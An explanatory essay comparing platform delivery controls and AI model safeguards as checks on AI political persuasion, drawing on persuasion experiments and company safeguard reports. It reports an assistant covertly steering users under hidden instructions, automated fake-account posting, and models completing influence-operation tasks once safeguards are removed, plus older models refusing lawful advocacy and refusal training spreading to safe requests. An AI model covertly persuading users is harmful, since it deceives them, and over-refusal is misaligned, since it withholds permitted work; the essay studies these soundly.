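# Delivery controls on political messages as a check on AI persuasion

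## How an AI-made political message reaches a voter

AI-enabled political persuasion is the use of AI to write, adapt, converse or post in order to change political views or votes. A campaign can ask a language model for forty versions of an ad, a chatbot can argue with a voter for as long as the voter stays, and a program can run accounts that pass for ordinary citizens. A message can change a vote only after it reaches a voter, and on the way it passes through the company that runs the model, the buyer of the ad and the platform that shows it. The policy question is where along that route a limit does the most good.

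Model safeguards are limits built into an AI model or the hosted service around it, such as trained refusals, usage rules and account monitoring. For example, a provider may forbid customers to write propaganda with its model and close the accounts of those who do. Delivery controls are rules or checks that apply where someone places, targets or shows a message. For example, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced ahead of the November midterms that it blocks new political, electoral and social-issue ads in the United States in the final week of a campaign (Meta, 2026).

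Meta's block stops a new ad whether a person or a model wrote it, but only on Meta's platforms. The provider's usage rule applies wherever the text ends up, whether in an ad, a leaflet or a phone script, as long as the writer used that provider's model. No provider stands between the writer and an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run and retrain.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) is an early report that applies the idea of intervening at different stages to language models. It grew out of an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy. The report uses a "kill chain", a list of the things an attacker has to get right in sequence. A propagandist needs a model that can write realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to spread the output, and an audience that the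 output can sway. That gives four places to intervene: model design, model access, content dissemination and belief formation. Goldstein and colleagues assessed possible measures for technical feasibility, social feasibility, downside risk and impact, without endorsing any single one. They also noted that influence operations can succeed without AI.

Their subject was covert propaganda in text, so the measures they listed for the dissemination stage included proof of personhood for anyone who posts and common standards for recording where digital content came from. They did not list ad archives or limits on ad targeting. For a campaign that buys its ads openly, "dissemination" is too broad a category, because different parties control different parts of it.

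### Six steps, and who controls each

1. Writing. Someone uses a model to produce a text, an image, a video or a reply. The user decides what to ask for, and the provider of a hosted model decides what the model will do. With an open-weight model the user decides both.
2. Placing. A buyer submits an ad, or an account holder posts. The platform accepts or refuses it, under its own rules and the law of the country.
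3. Targeting. The buyer picks an audience, using whatever options the platform offers and the law allows.
4. Delivery. The platform picks which members of that audience see the ad, and when.
5. Receiving. The person takes the message in or scrolls past it. This is up to the voter, although the platform controls how often the occasion arises.
6. Accepting. The voter believes the message or does not. The writer can only try to make belief likelier.

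Exposure means that a person receives a persuasive message, and it depends mostly on placing, targeting and delivery. Effect given exposure is the average change in attitude or vote among the people who receive the message, and it depends on how good the message is and who those people are. Most delivery controls act on exposure. Labels are harder to classify because the platform attaches them at delivery, but any effect they have occurs when the person accepts or rejects the message.

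Microtargeting is a narrower form of targeting that shows different messages to narrow groups chosen from personal data. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) divides it into three operations: collecting the data, finding groups likely to be susceptible to a certain message, and sending each group a tailored message. Its example is a Green Party that wants votes in one Amsterdam neighbourhood. If the party sends everyone there the same message, that is ordinary targeting. If it skips people who never vote and writes to some residents about cheap solar panels and to others about cars in the city centre, that is microtargeting. The size of the audience matters less than how similar the party considers its members. Language models are relevant to the last operation because they can make personalized content cheaper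 to produce, as Goldstein and colleagues expected.

### Ads, conversations and accounts

AI persuasion comes in three forms, and they do not all travel the same route.

AI-written ads and messages follow the six steps most closely. A paid ad on a social platform goes through all six. A campaign email or text message skips the step where the platform chooses the audience, because the sender already has a list of recipients.

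In a persuasive conversation, the model writes each reply in response to what the voter has just said. Goldstein and colleagues listed one-on-one chatbots as a tactic that language models might make possible. If the voter opens the chatbot on their own initiative, there is no ad to review or audience to select, and one company may run both the model and the channel. If a campaign instead buys an ad that leads to a chatbot, the platform can check the ad and the page it links to, but not the replies the model has yet to write.

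Automated accounts post and reply as if they were ordinary users. Goldstein and colleagues describe a researcher who retrained a publicly available model on posts from the forum 4chan and had it post automatically more than 30,000 times in three days. Because such accounts don't buy ads, they make no declaration to an ad seller and don't appear in ad archives. The platform's main recourse is to find and delete them. Meta reports that since 2017 it has removed 200 networks of "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for groups of accounts that work together deceptively, but that count excludes any networks it missed.

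### One video ad, from purchase to archive

Suppose a committee backing a candidate for governor of Ohio wants to run a thirty-second video on Facebook and Instagram in October 2026. The committee made the video with an AI tool from a company other than Meta. It shows laid-off workers outside a closed factory, but neither the workers nor the factory is real.

Before a political committee can run an ad, Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires it to complete an authorization process and attach a verified "Paid for by" disclaimer. Authorization is a form of advertiser verification, which checks the identity of the ad's buyer. The committee must also disclose any AI-made photorealistic images, video or realistic audio that depict invented people or events. This disclosure rule does not cover the ad's script, even if a language model wrote all of it, or AI-written variants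 of the caption.

Since June 1, 2026, Meta has also used automated detection to look for AI-made media. When the system detects it, an "AI Info" label appears under "About this ad", which viewers can open from the three-dot menu.

Meta then reviews the ad. According to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the review relies primarily on automated tools, starts before the ad runs and usually ends within 24 hours. It can cover the video, the text, the targeting choices and the page the ad links to. If the committee submitted the ad without a disclaimer, this is the first point at which Meta might notice that it is an undeclared political ad. An ad fails review if Meta judges it to be political and it lacks a disclaimer. Meta acknowledges that the process may not catch every violation.

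An ad that has appeared on at least one person's screen before the final-week block begins may keep running during it. A committee with forty versions of an ad would therefore want to show each one at least once before then.

Now the committee chooses its audience. On the account that Instagram gives of its ad system, advertisers can select by age, location and interests. They can upload a list of email addresses, or ask for a "lookalike" audience of people who resemble those on a list. Say the committee picks people aged 45 to 64 around Youngstown. When one of them opens the app, the system gathers the ads whose chosen audience includes that person and runs an auction among them. Each ad gets a total value score from three main ingredients:

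- the advertiser's bid;
- the estimated action rate, a prediction of how likely this particular person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visiting its website;
- a quality score, which draws on things like how often people hide the ad and whether its language is sensational.

The ad with the highest total wins, so the committee can lose to a shoe shop that bid less. The same bid can also win the auction to reach one person but not their neighbour, because the estimated action rate differs from person to person. These estimates improve as people view, click or hide the ad, so delivery can shift during a campaign even if the committee does not change its audience settings.

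Budgets are seldom large enough to reach everyone in the chosen audience. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains that Facebook selects who within that audience sees the ad, based on both the advertiser's goal and its own, such as the time people spend on the platform. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) had already examined whether the content of a campaign ad affects which users Facebook shows it to. A rule that restricts only the advertiser's choices does not restrict the platform's selection.

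The ad also enters Meta's Ad Library, which is an ad archive, a public, searchable record of ads showing who paid, how much they spent and whom they reached. Political ads stay in it for seven years, with spending given as a range. In February 2026 the library held more than 18 million US entries. Other ads appear only while they run, so an undeclared political ad that Meta never detects is visible for a few days or weeks, without the spending data, and is then removed.

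Meta can remove the ad at any time. Users can report it, automated systems can flag it, and Meta can review it again after it goes live and restrict the account behind it. If the ad lacks a required disclaimer, Meta takes it down and adds it to the archive. Removal prevents further exposure, but some people may already have seen the video.

### The two European laws

The same committee could not buy this ad in the European Union, where Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in autumn 2025 as a new law took effect. That law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), or TTPA, has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Ad sellers must ask every buyer whether an ad is political, and publishers must label political ads with the payer and any targeting. Online political ads can be targeted or algorithmically delivered using personal data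 only under three conditions, summarized in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026): the data come directly from the person, the person has given explicit and separate consent, and no profiling uses sensitive categories such as political opinions.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, a general law on online services, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks arising from their design or use. These risks include harm to civic discourse and elections. The companies must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) set out.

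Both duties apply whether a person or a model wrote the message. The TTPA does not regulate what political ads may claim, and it exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity. The DSA's duty is vaguer but wider, because it covers use of the service, which includes fake accounts as well as ads.

### Receiving and accepting

The last two steps belong to the voter, and the standard account of them comes from the American political scientist John Zaller. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, took over from earlier research a model in which opinion changes in two stages: a person receives a political communication, and then accepts or rejects it. He made it the core of his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In symbols, for one message and one person,

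P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given receipt).

In a hypothetical example, a message reaches 200,000 of a million voters and one in a hundred of those recipients accepts it, so 2,000 people change their minds. A better writer, human or machine, who doubles the acceptance rate raises that to 4,000. A delivery control that then halves the number of recipients brings it back to 2,000, provided the people it cuts off are as persuadable as the rest. That condition may not hold, because platforms do not deliver ads at random. A control that cut off mainly the people most open to the message would more than halve its effect.

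In Zaller's model, receiving a message means both encountering and understanding it, so having it appear on a screen is not enough. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at rejecting those that go against their leanings. This is because, according to the course handout *Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist an uncongenial argument only to the extent that they have the contextual information to see that it conflicts with their predispositions. People who pay little attention to politics are harder to reach but easier to persuade. A "Paid for by" line is this kind of contextual information because it may show a viewer which side the factory video supports.

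In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) says the core model of his earlier book still works well if properly applied, but that he overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. Those opinions are the positions people report in surveys after taking their cue from political leaders. He was struck by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's work on partisans who adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. An ad or a chatbot that changes people's survey answers therefore may not change how they vote.

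## Whether reach or persuasiveness sets the limit

Anyone who pays for persuasion can turn Zaller's two steps, receiving and accepting, into a price:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per exposure ÷ effect given exposure.

If it costs $1 to get one person to take in a message, and the message changes one mind in twenty, each changed mind costs $20. Doubling the price of exposure raises that to $40, and so does halving the message's effectiveness. Because the two changes have the same effect, the comparison between delivery controls and model safeguards depends on what an audience costs and how strongly a message affects it.

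### Chatbots against campaign ads

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated both numbers for chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They ran two survey experiments with more than 10,400 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

The first experiment, in December 2024, measured support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition. One group watched an unrelated video. Another watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supports the policy. The researchers chose that video because it had worked unusually well in earlier research. The rest had a typed conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the policy. The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards, and about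 5 points of that remained five weeks later. The researchers detected no difference between the two.

Three minutes is long for a political ad, so the second experiment used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and added two issues, transgender people's use of restrooms and opposition to a $15 federal minimum wage. The chatbot again did no better than the ads. Both brought about the same share of people to the advocated position, and the ads did slightly better on a five-point agreement scale.

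The participants in these experiments had agreed to give their attention. To find out what it costs to get people's attention outside an experiment, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The ads produced 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one statement, at a cost of $3.63 each. Running the model added about five cents per conversation. Dividing the total of $3.68 by the 5-point effect that lasted gives $74 per persuaded voter. The figure fell to $53 in a second Meta campaign, which offered people $1 to chat, and to $48 with recruiting on Prolific.

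The comparison with ordinary advertising uses YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip. Campaign practitioners put the 2024 price at about $50 per thousand showings, or five cents each. Because viewers can still look away, the researchers asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the experimental effect would survive in the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1%. That reduces the effect from 5 points to 0.05 points, which gives a cost of $100 per person persuaded ($0.05 divided by 0.0005).

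### Which costs matter

Almost all of the $3.68 is spent on getting someone to start typing. The table shows how the $74 figure changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.68 | $74 |
| Computing costs ten times as much | $4.13 | $83 |
| Recruitment costs twice as much | $7.31 | $146 |
| The conversation is half as persuasive | $3.68 | $147 |

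Making computing ten times more expensive adds only about 12% to the total cost of a persuasion campaign of this kind, so a policy that raised the price of running models would barely affect it. Doubling the price of recruitment nearly doubles the total, and a delivery control could raise the price that much by closing the cheapest way to reach people.

Model safeguards can still be useful despite the five-cent figure. They are meant to change what the model will say, and a safeguard that made the model half as persuasive would raise the cost of persuasion as much as a control that doubled the price of the audience. This assumes that the campaign cannot switch to another model, which is a separate problem.

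A cheap method may still run out of people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would yield only about 5,500 votes under Chen and colleagues' assumptions. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad that offered payment, and 73 of them typed two or more statements to the chatbot. If the same share of 130 million American adults did so, that would yield about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and yield about 21,000 votes.

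Chen and colleagues judged that chatbots are harder to scale than ads, but their figures support this only weakly. Per million people shown an ad, the chatbot gains about 440 votes and the YouTube video about 500. The video's real advantage may be much larger or much smaller, depending on the 1% assumption.

### How fragile the $100 is

If an ad costs five cents per showing and has a 5-point effect in an experiment, it costs $1 per persuaded voter when the full effect survives outside the experiment. If only 1% of the effect survives, the cost rises to $100. The median expert estimate was 14%, which gives about $7, and the most optimistic was 60%, which gives less than $2. The ad costs less than the chatbot's $74 per persuaded voter if more than about 1.4% of its experimental effect survives.

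The price of a showing is also uncertain. Google's figures for these ads range from $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings, well below the practitioners' $50. At those prices, an ad would cost about $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, even with the 1% assumption.

Chen and colleagues applied a harsh discount because field experiments often find very small effects from campaigning and experts tend to overestimate how persuasive messages are. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect, even though they noticed that people who came through Meta engaged with it less than people on Prolific did. If conversations also kept only 14% of their effect, the $74 would become more than $500. The researchers acknowledged both assumptions, but the ranking reverses under different, equally reasonable ones. The breakdown of the chatbot's cost is more reliable because it comes from money they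 spent.

A "persuaded voter" here is also someone who tells a survey they support a tuition policy. As Zaller later stressed, such answers may have little influence on how people vote.

### How large the effects of conversation are

The models in those experiments are now old. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the experiments with newer models and found that they were more persuasive than the ads. In August 2025, four models raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, against 13.5 for a human advocate's video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an ad. The ad estimate came from the earlier experiment and was adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

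So the newer models were 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as the ads. If their lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the $74 would fall to between $32 and $49. That assumption is very uncertain, because this time the researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, some of which the researchers had retrained to persuade. The average effect was 9.4 points on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would achieve 15.9. These figures measure how far the average answer moved, not the share of people who changed sides, so they can't be used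 directly in the cost formula.

Those experiments also compared conversation with a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with another. In a follow-up with participants one month after the first of the three studies, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Elections are a harder test than policy issues, because people usually know the candidates already. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models talk to voters ahead of national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Tadepalli reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the effects were several times larger than those of typical political ads. Chen, Kalla and Le point out that this comparison is weakened because the figures for ads came from earlier experiments with different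 participants and settings.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The AI normally replied almost instantly, with an average of 294 words. When the researchers made it write messages as short and as slowly as a debater, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

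This matters for reach because the AI's advantage depended on people reading a lot of text. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants were paid. A voter who gives a campaign's chatbot thirty seconds will see little of what made the AI better than a canvasser. The $3.68 conversation on Meta needed only one typed statement to count, so treating it as equal to a full survey conversation is generous.

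Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A conversation in the last week before an election is therefore worth several times as much to a campaign as one in the spring.

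### Getting people to act

Campaigns also want supporters to sign petitions, give money and turn out. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The share who signed was higher than among people who had a neutral chat, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

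Across models and instructions, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was close to zero. Instructing the model to argue with facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but it produced the smallest rise in signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment, 16.2 points. The largest rise, 23.7 points, came from letting the model combine all the other strategies. Opinion change came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

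In the cost formula, "effect given exposure" differs for each outcome, so a developer that tested a safeguard only on opinion change could miss how well its model mobilizes supporters. Every strategy worked fairly well, so the wording of the appeal mattered less than one might expect. The researchers suggest that the main limit may be getting people to see and engage with the message.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

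In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that had to fit into people's ordinary use of an AI assistant. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

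For one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The second group used an unmodified assistant. The third group did too, but each person had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual spread of people's answers), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. To translate this roughly into votes, the researchers looked at support for a basic income of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, and the hidden campaign shifted it by 1 point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

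Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up, even though the researchers had chosen it because it is relevant to so many conversations about work and money. They were also paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered a mention of it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's assistant, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

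But rarity cannot explain most of the gap. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimated effect of 0.068 among the people reached. If rarity explained the whole gap, that estimate would have been close to 0.36. So in the roughly tenfold gap, a factor of about two comes from half the people missing the argument, and a factor of about five comes from the argument having little effect on those who heard it.

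Velez and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the second part. Hidden-persuasion conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open ones, and the hidden messages came in the middle of a discussion about something else. The effect may also have faded over time. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, but this comparison is not a clean experiment because users' own behaviour determined who was in it.

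The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. The same two models were able to persuade people when they could argue openly. In a separate survey experiment, they moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

The need to go unnoticed held the assistant back by limiting how often it could raise the subject and how long it could argue. Even so, users in that group were slightly more likely to say the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted the larger effect would have to argue openly, where users, auditors and regulators could see it.

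The result also shows that a yes-or-no measure of exposure is too crude, because a passing remark and a 14-minute argument both count as one exposure but have very different effects. A control that only reduces the number of people reached leaves long conversations as persuasive as before, while one that limits how long or how insistently a chatbot can argue would reduce its effect on the people it reaches.

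### The dispute over attention

Most people in this debate accept that AI can persuade someone who talks to it. They disagree about how often that will happen outside a study and how much it would matter.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to keep consuming little political news however much they use AI. They think AI will mostly reinforce existing habits and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce at scale. They expect larger effects elsewhere, for instance where AI lets less capable groups produce content they could not make before. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. In a separate opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he worries more about a slow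 loss of trust in institutions than about AI swinging elections soon.

Ben Tappin makes the general argument in his essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. He also worked on the Hackenburg experiments, so the argument comes from someone who helped produce the persuasion results. Hackenburg and colleagues write in their study of expert persuaders that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person. The numbers above fit this. The newer models were about twice as persuasive as campaign ads, whereas one video may reach a hundred people and another ten million.

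The number of people who see a message can vary widely and still be hard for a regulator to control, because the variation may come from causes that no rule affects. Choosing between policies requires knowing how much a given rule reduces exposure and how much a given safeguard reduces the message's persuasive effect.

Another sceptical argument, from Tadepalli, is that if every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to superhuman persuasion, there should be evidence of it, and he finds none. This is a reason to doubt the most dramatic predictions, but a weaker reason to doubt moderate ones. At between $32 and $74 per persuaded voter, a campaign that spent $1 million on chatbots would persuade roughly 14,000 to 31,000 people, even if the effects were as large as in the laboratory. Spread across a large country, that would be almost impossible to detect in an election result. Linch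 (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks the laboratory advantage probably does not carry over, but warns that AI's persuasive abilities are much harder to measure than its abilities in mathematics or hacking.

Those more worried about AI persuasion point first to close elections. Velez and colleagues found only a small effect, but say one of that size could matter in a close race. Suppose a state has a million voters, and a fifth of them use the same assistant. If it moved 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, 2,000 votes would switch and the margin would change by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, which is more than the winning margin in some elections.

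The example's assumptions favour the worried side, however. It uses the 1-point estimate for basic income, but the true effect could be zero. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects on more polarized issues and in prominent elections. The same arithmetic applies to any small influence, including ordinary ads. If both sides use AI about equally well, much of the effect may cancel out. The case for special concern is strongest where one actor has an advantage its opponents cannot match, such as control of a popular assistant.

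The other reply is that exposure will become less scarce because people are using chatbots more and more. Chen and colleagues themselves expected the risk to grow for this reason. This trend helps a company that runs an assistant more than it helps a campaign. The company does not have to pay $3.63 to start each conversation, because users come on their own, although they seldom bring up politics. A campaign does not control the assistant and still has to draw people to its own chatbot.

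But a campaign may have cheaper routes than Meta ads. Many campaigns already have lists of phone numbers, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. If a text cost three cents and one recipient in fifty replied and started a conversation, recruitment would cost $1.50 per conversation. With five cents of computing and the same 5-point effect, each persuaded voter would cost $31. These figures are invented to illustrate how the price of exposure depends on the channel. If a control raises the price of social media ads but not of text messages, a campaign that has the phone numbers can move its chatbot to text.

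## What safeguards inside AI models can and cannot stop

A safeguard in the model still applies when a campaign moves its chatbot from social media to text messages. But it is useful only if it can detect harmful persuasion using what the provider can see, which is often just a request for some text.

### Refusals

Developers train a model to decline certain kinds of request. Each refusal applies to a single request, and the model has to identify the kind of request from its wording.

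Older models often refused too many requests, including some for ordinary, lawful advocacy. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals, includes one in which Meta's Llama 2 would not draft a tweet in favour of legal abortion. Claude 3 Haiku would not write an email encouraging atheism, on the grounds that its role was to inform people rather than persuade them.

Newer models rarely decline requests to argue about political issues. Chen, Kalla and Le told seven frontier models to argue about the minimum wage and college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The models complied in every conversation of the first experiment and in all but one of the second, where Claude discussed both sides instead. Arguing about the minimum wage is legitimate, so the models were not malfunctioning, but refusals did nothing to limit the persuasion these experiments measured.

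Some developers set a narrower limit. According to *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), OpenAI announced before the 2024 US presidential election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when users asked. This protects voters who ask a chatbot for advice, but it matters less to a campaign that wants help promoting its candidate.

### Drawing a line within politics

A developer could try to train a model to refuse manipulation while still helping with other political requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. They had in mind uses such as a civics tutor, which should answer factual questions about an election but not write targeted propaganda.

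An ideal model would refuse every request it should refuse and no others. A real model's probability of refusing changes gradually from one request to a similar one, so training it to refuse more of the requests it should refuse tends to make it refuse more of the acceptable requests that resemble them.

The researchers trained the model on about 40,000 political requests that it was supposed to refuse. Its refusal rate on new requests of this kind rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. But its refusal rate also rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a standard set of 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words or subjects. XSTest is not about politics, so the training had made the model refuse safe requests far beyond the intended subject. On three general safety benchmarks, the average rate of unsafe replies fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, so a developer who looked only at those benchmarks would have missed this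 problem.

López-Ávila and colleagues then tried to train the model to better distinguish legitimate requests from those it should refuse, using pairs that share a topic but differ in intent. One request might ask for a summary of the arguments about a local tax, and the other for a message designed to frighten pensioners about it. In a separate training run, they added about 5,000 of the legitimate requests and tested the result on 1,539 new pairs. Wrongful refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

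That is a large improvement, but the remaining errors matter if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 political requests are manipulative. At the improved rates, the model would refuse 88 of those 100 and about 410 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so more than four in five refusals would be of legitimate requests. Without the added examples, it would refuse 92 manipulative requests and about 3,260 legitimate ones. These figures are probably too pessimistic for everyday use, because the researchers chose legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones.

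Their evidence is also limited because language models generated the test requests and judged the replies, and most of the experiments used one small model. The researchers say that where to draw the line is a normative choice for whoever deploys the model.

A more basic problem is that the request may not reveal the user's intent. For example, someone might ask for a friendly comment from a nurse who is worried about hospital waiting times. That person may be a nurse, a union volunteer collecting sample letters, or an operator with fifty fake accounts. The model could write the same comment for all three. The third use is harmful because of who posts the comment and under what name, and the model has no access to that information.

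Acceptable requests are easier to separate from harmful ones when a developer bases the distinction on deception. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as those for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, including some for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. These scores are much better than those López-Ávila and colleagues reported, but the task was different because Anthropic treats ordinary campaign persuasion as acceptable.

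Anthropic also simulated longer conversations in which someone tries to set up an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. These scores are lower probably because a single step of such an operation can look harmless.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic thinks these models would still need substantial human direction. This is good evidence that safeguards can stop a model from using an ability it has, at least when the task is plainly an influence operation.

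### Training for even-handedness

Even-handedness training targets the model's own political slant. The slant is hard to recognize in a single reply, because each caveat or choice of emphasis may be defensible. It shows up when someone compares the model's replies to matching requests from the left and the right.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such a comparison from 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism. In one example, a frontier model wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam, instead offering a more limited critique of particular practices and movements.

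They used two scores. Sentiment consistency measures whether the model uses similar rhetoric for both sides, and helpfulness consistency measures whether it gives both sides a full answer. A model that hedges about everything can do well on the first, and a model that adopts whatever slant the user wants can do well on the second. To stop the model from learning to hedge, the researchers multiplied two terms in the reward for balance:

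reward = balance of framing × helpfulness.

A second model scored each reply's balance by comparing it with a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference text, giving the highest score to replies midway between them. The reward was this score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an evasive reply earned little even if it was perfectly balanced. For other training requests, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

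Training on only about 1,000 prompts raised the sentiment consistency of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best frontier model in the comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. After training, Qwen3-14B also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's public test of even-handedness, which the researchers had not used in training.

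The same model can score very differently on different tests. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's test but 38% on sentiment consistency. Anthropic reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 on its own test, but these scores do not rule out slanted word choice. The scores from Phan and colleagues also have weaknesses. Language models wrote the reference texts and judged the replies, the topics are mostly American, and each test covers a single exchange.

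Neither test measures whether a slanted reply changes anyone's vote. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models shifted people's attitudes when instructed to argue for a side but had no detectable effect when they only discussed the topic. However, Phan and colleagues cite a study of 935 voters by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which brief conversations with a model reduced stated support for Donald Trump among about a fifth of his supporters. The evidence that models can persuade on instruction is strong, but the evidence on whether unrequested slant persuades people is mixed.

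Even-handedness training does little to stop a model from writing persuasive messages on instruction. An even-handed model will attack either party with equal skill, and a campaign needs only the attack on its opponent. Phan and colleagues tested the model with requests to argue both for and against each subject, so the jump in helpfulness means the trained model writes one-sided arguments more readily than before. The training makes the model fairer to the two sides but doesn't reduce the amount of persuasion.

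### Rules on campaigning

Usage rules restrict what customers may use a model for, so a provider has to know who is asking and what they will do with the text to enforce them.

OpenAI and Anthropic set different limits on campaign content. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits customers from creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, including images and video. Campaigns may use OpenAI's products for work that people direct, such as internal briefings, planning, translation and everyday writing. Anthropic prohibits deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics and misleading information about voting, but treats creating campaign content as a legitimate use.

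So a committee that wants forty honest versions of an ad for its candidate would probably break OpenAI's rule but not Anthropic's, and it could use Anthropic's models instead. OpenAI's rule might still reduce the total amount of AI campaign material, but only to the extent that other providers have similar rules or committees prefer OpenAI's models for other reasons.

The word "scaled" also makes the rule hard to enforce from a single conversation, because a staff member drafting a speech may make a similar request to one drafting the first of a thousand personalized emails. The rule names candidates, parties and ballot measures, which leaves out a general argument about the minimum wage, although OpenAI also mentioned restrictions on lobbying in 2025.

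OpenAI and Anthropic both describe enforcement systems, but their election posts give no figures for how many campaigns break the rules or how many of those the companies catch. The effect of usage rules on lawful campaigning is therefore unknown.

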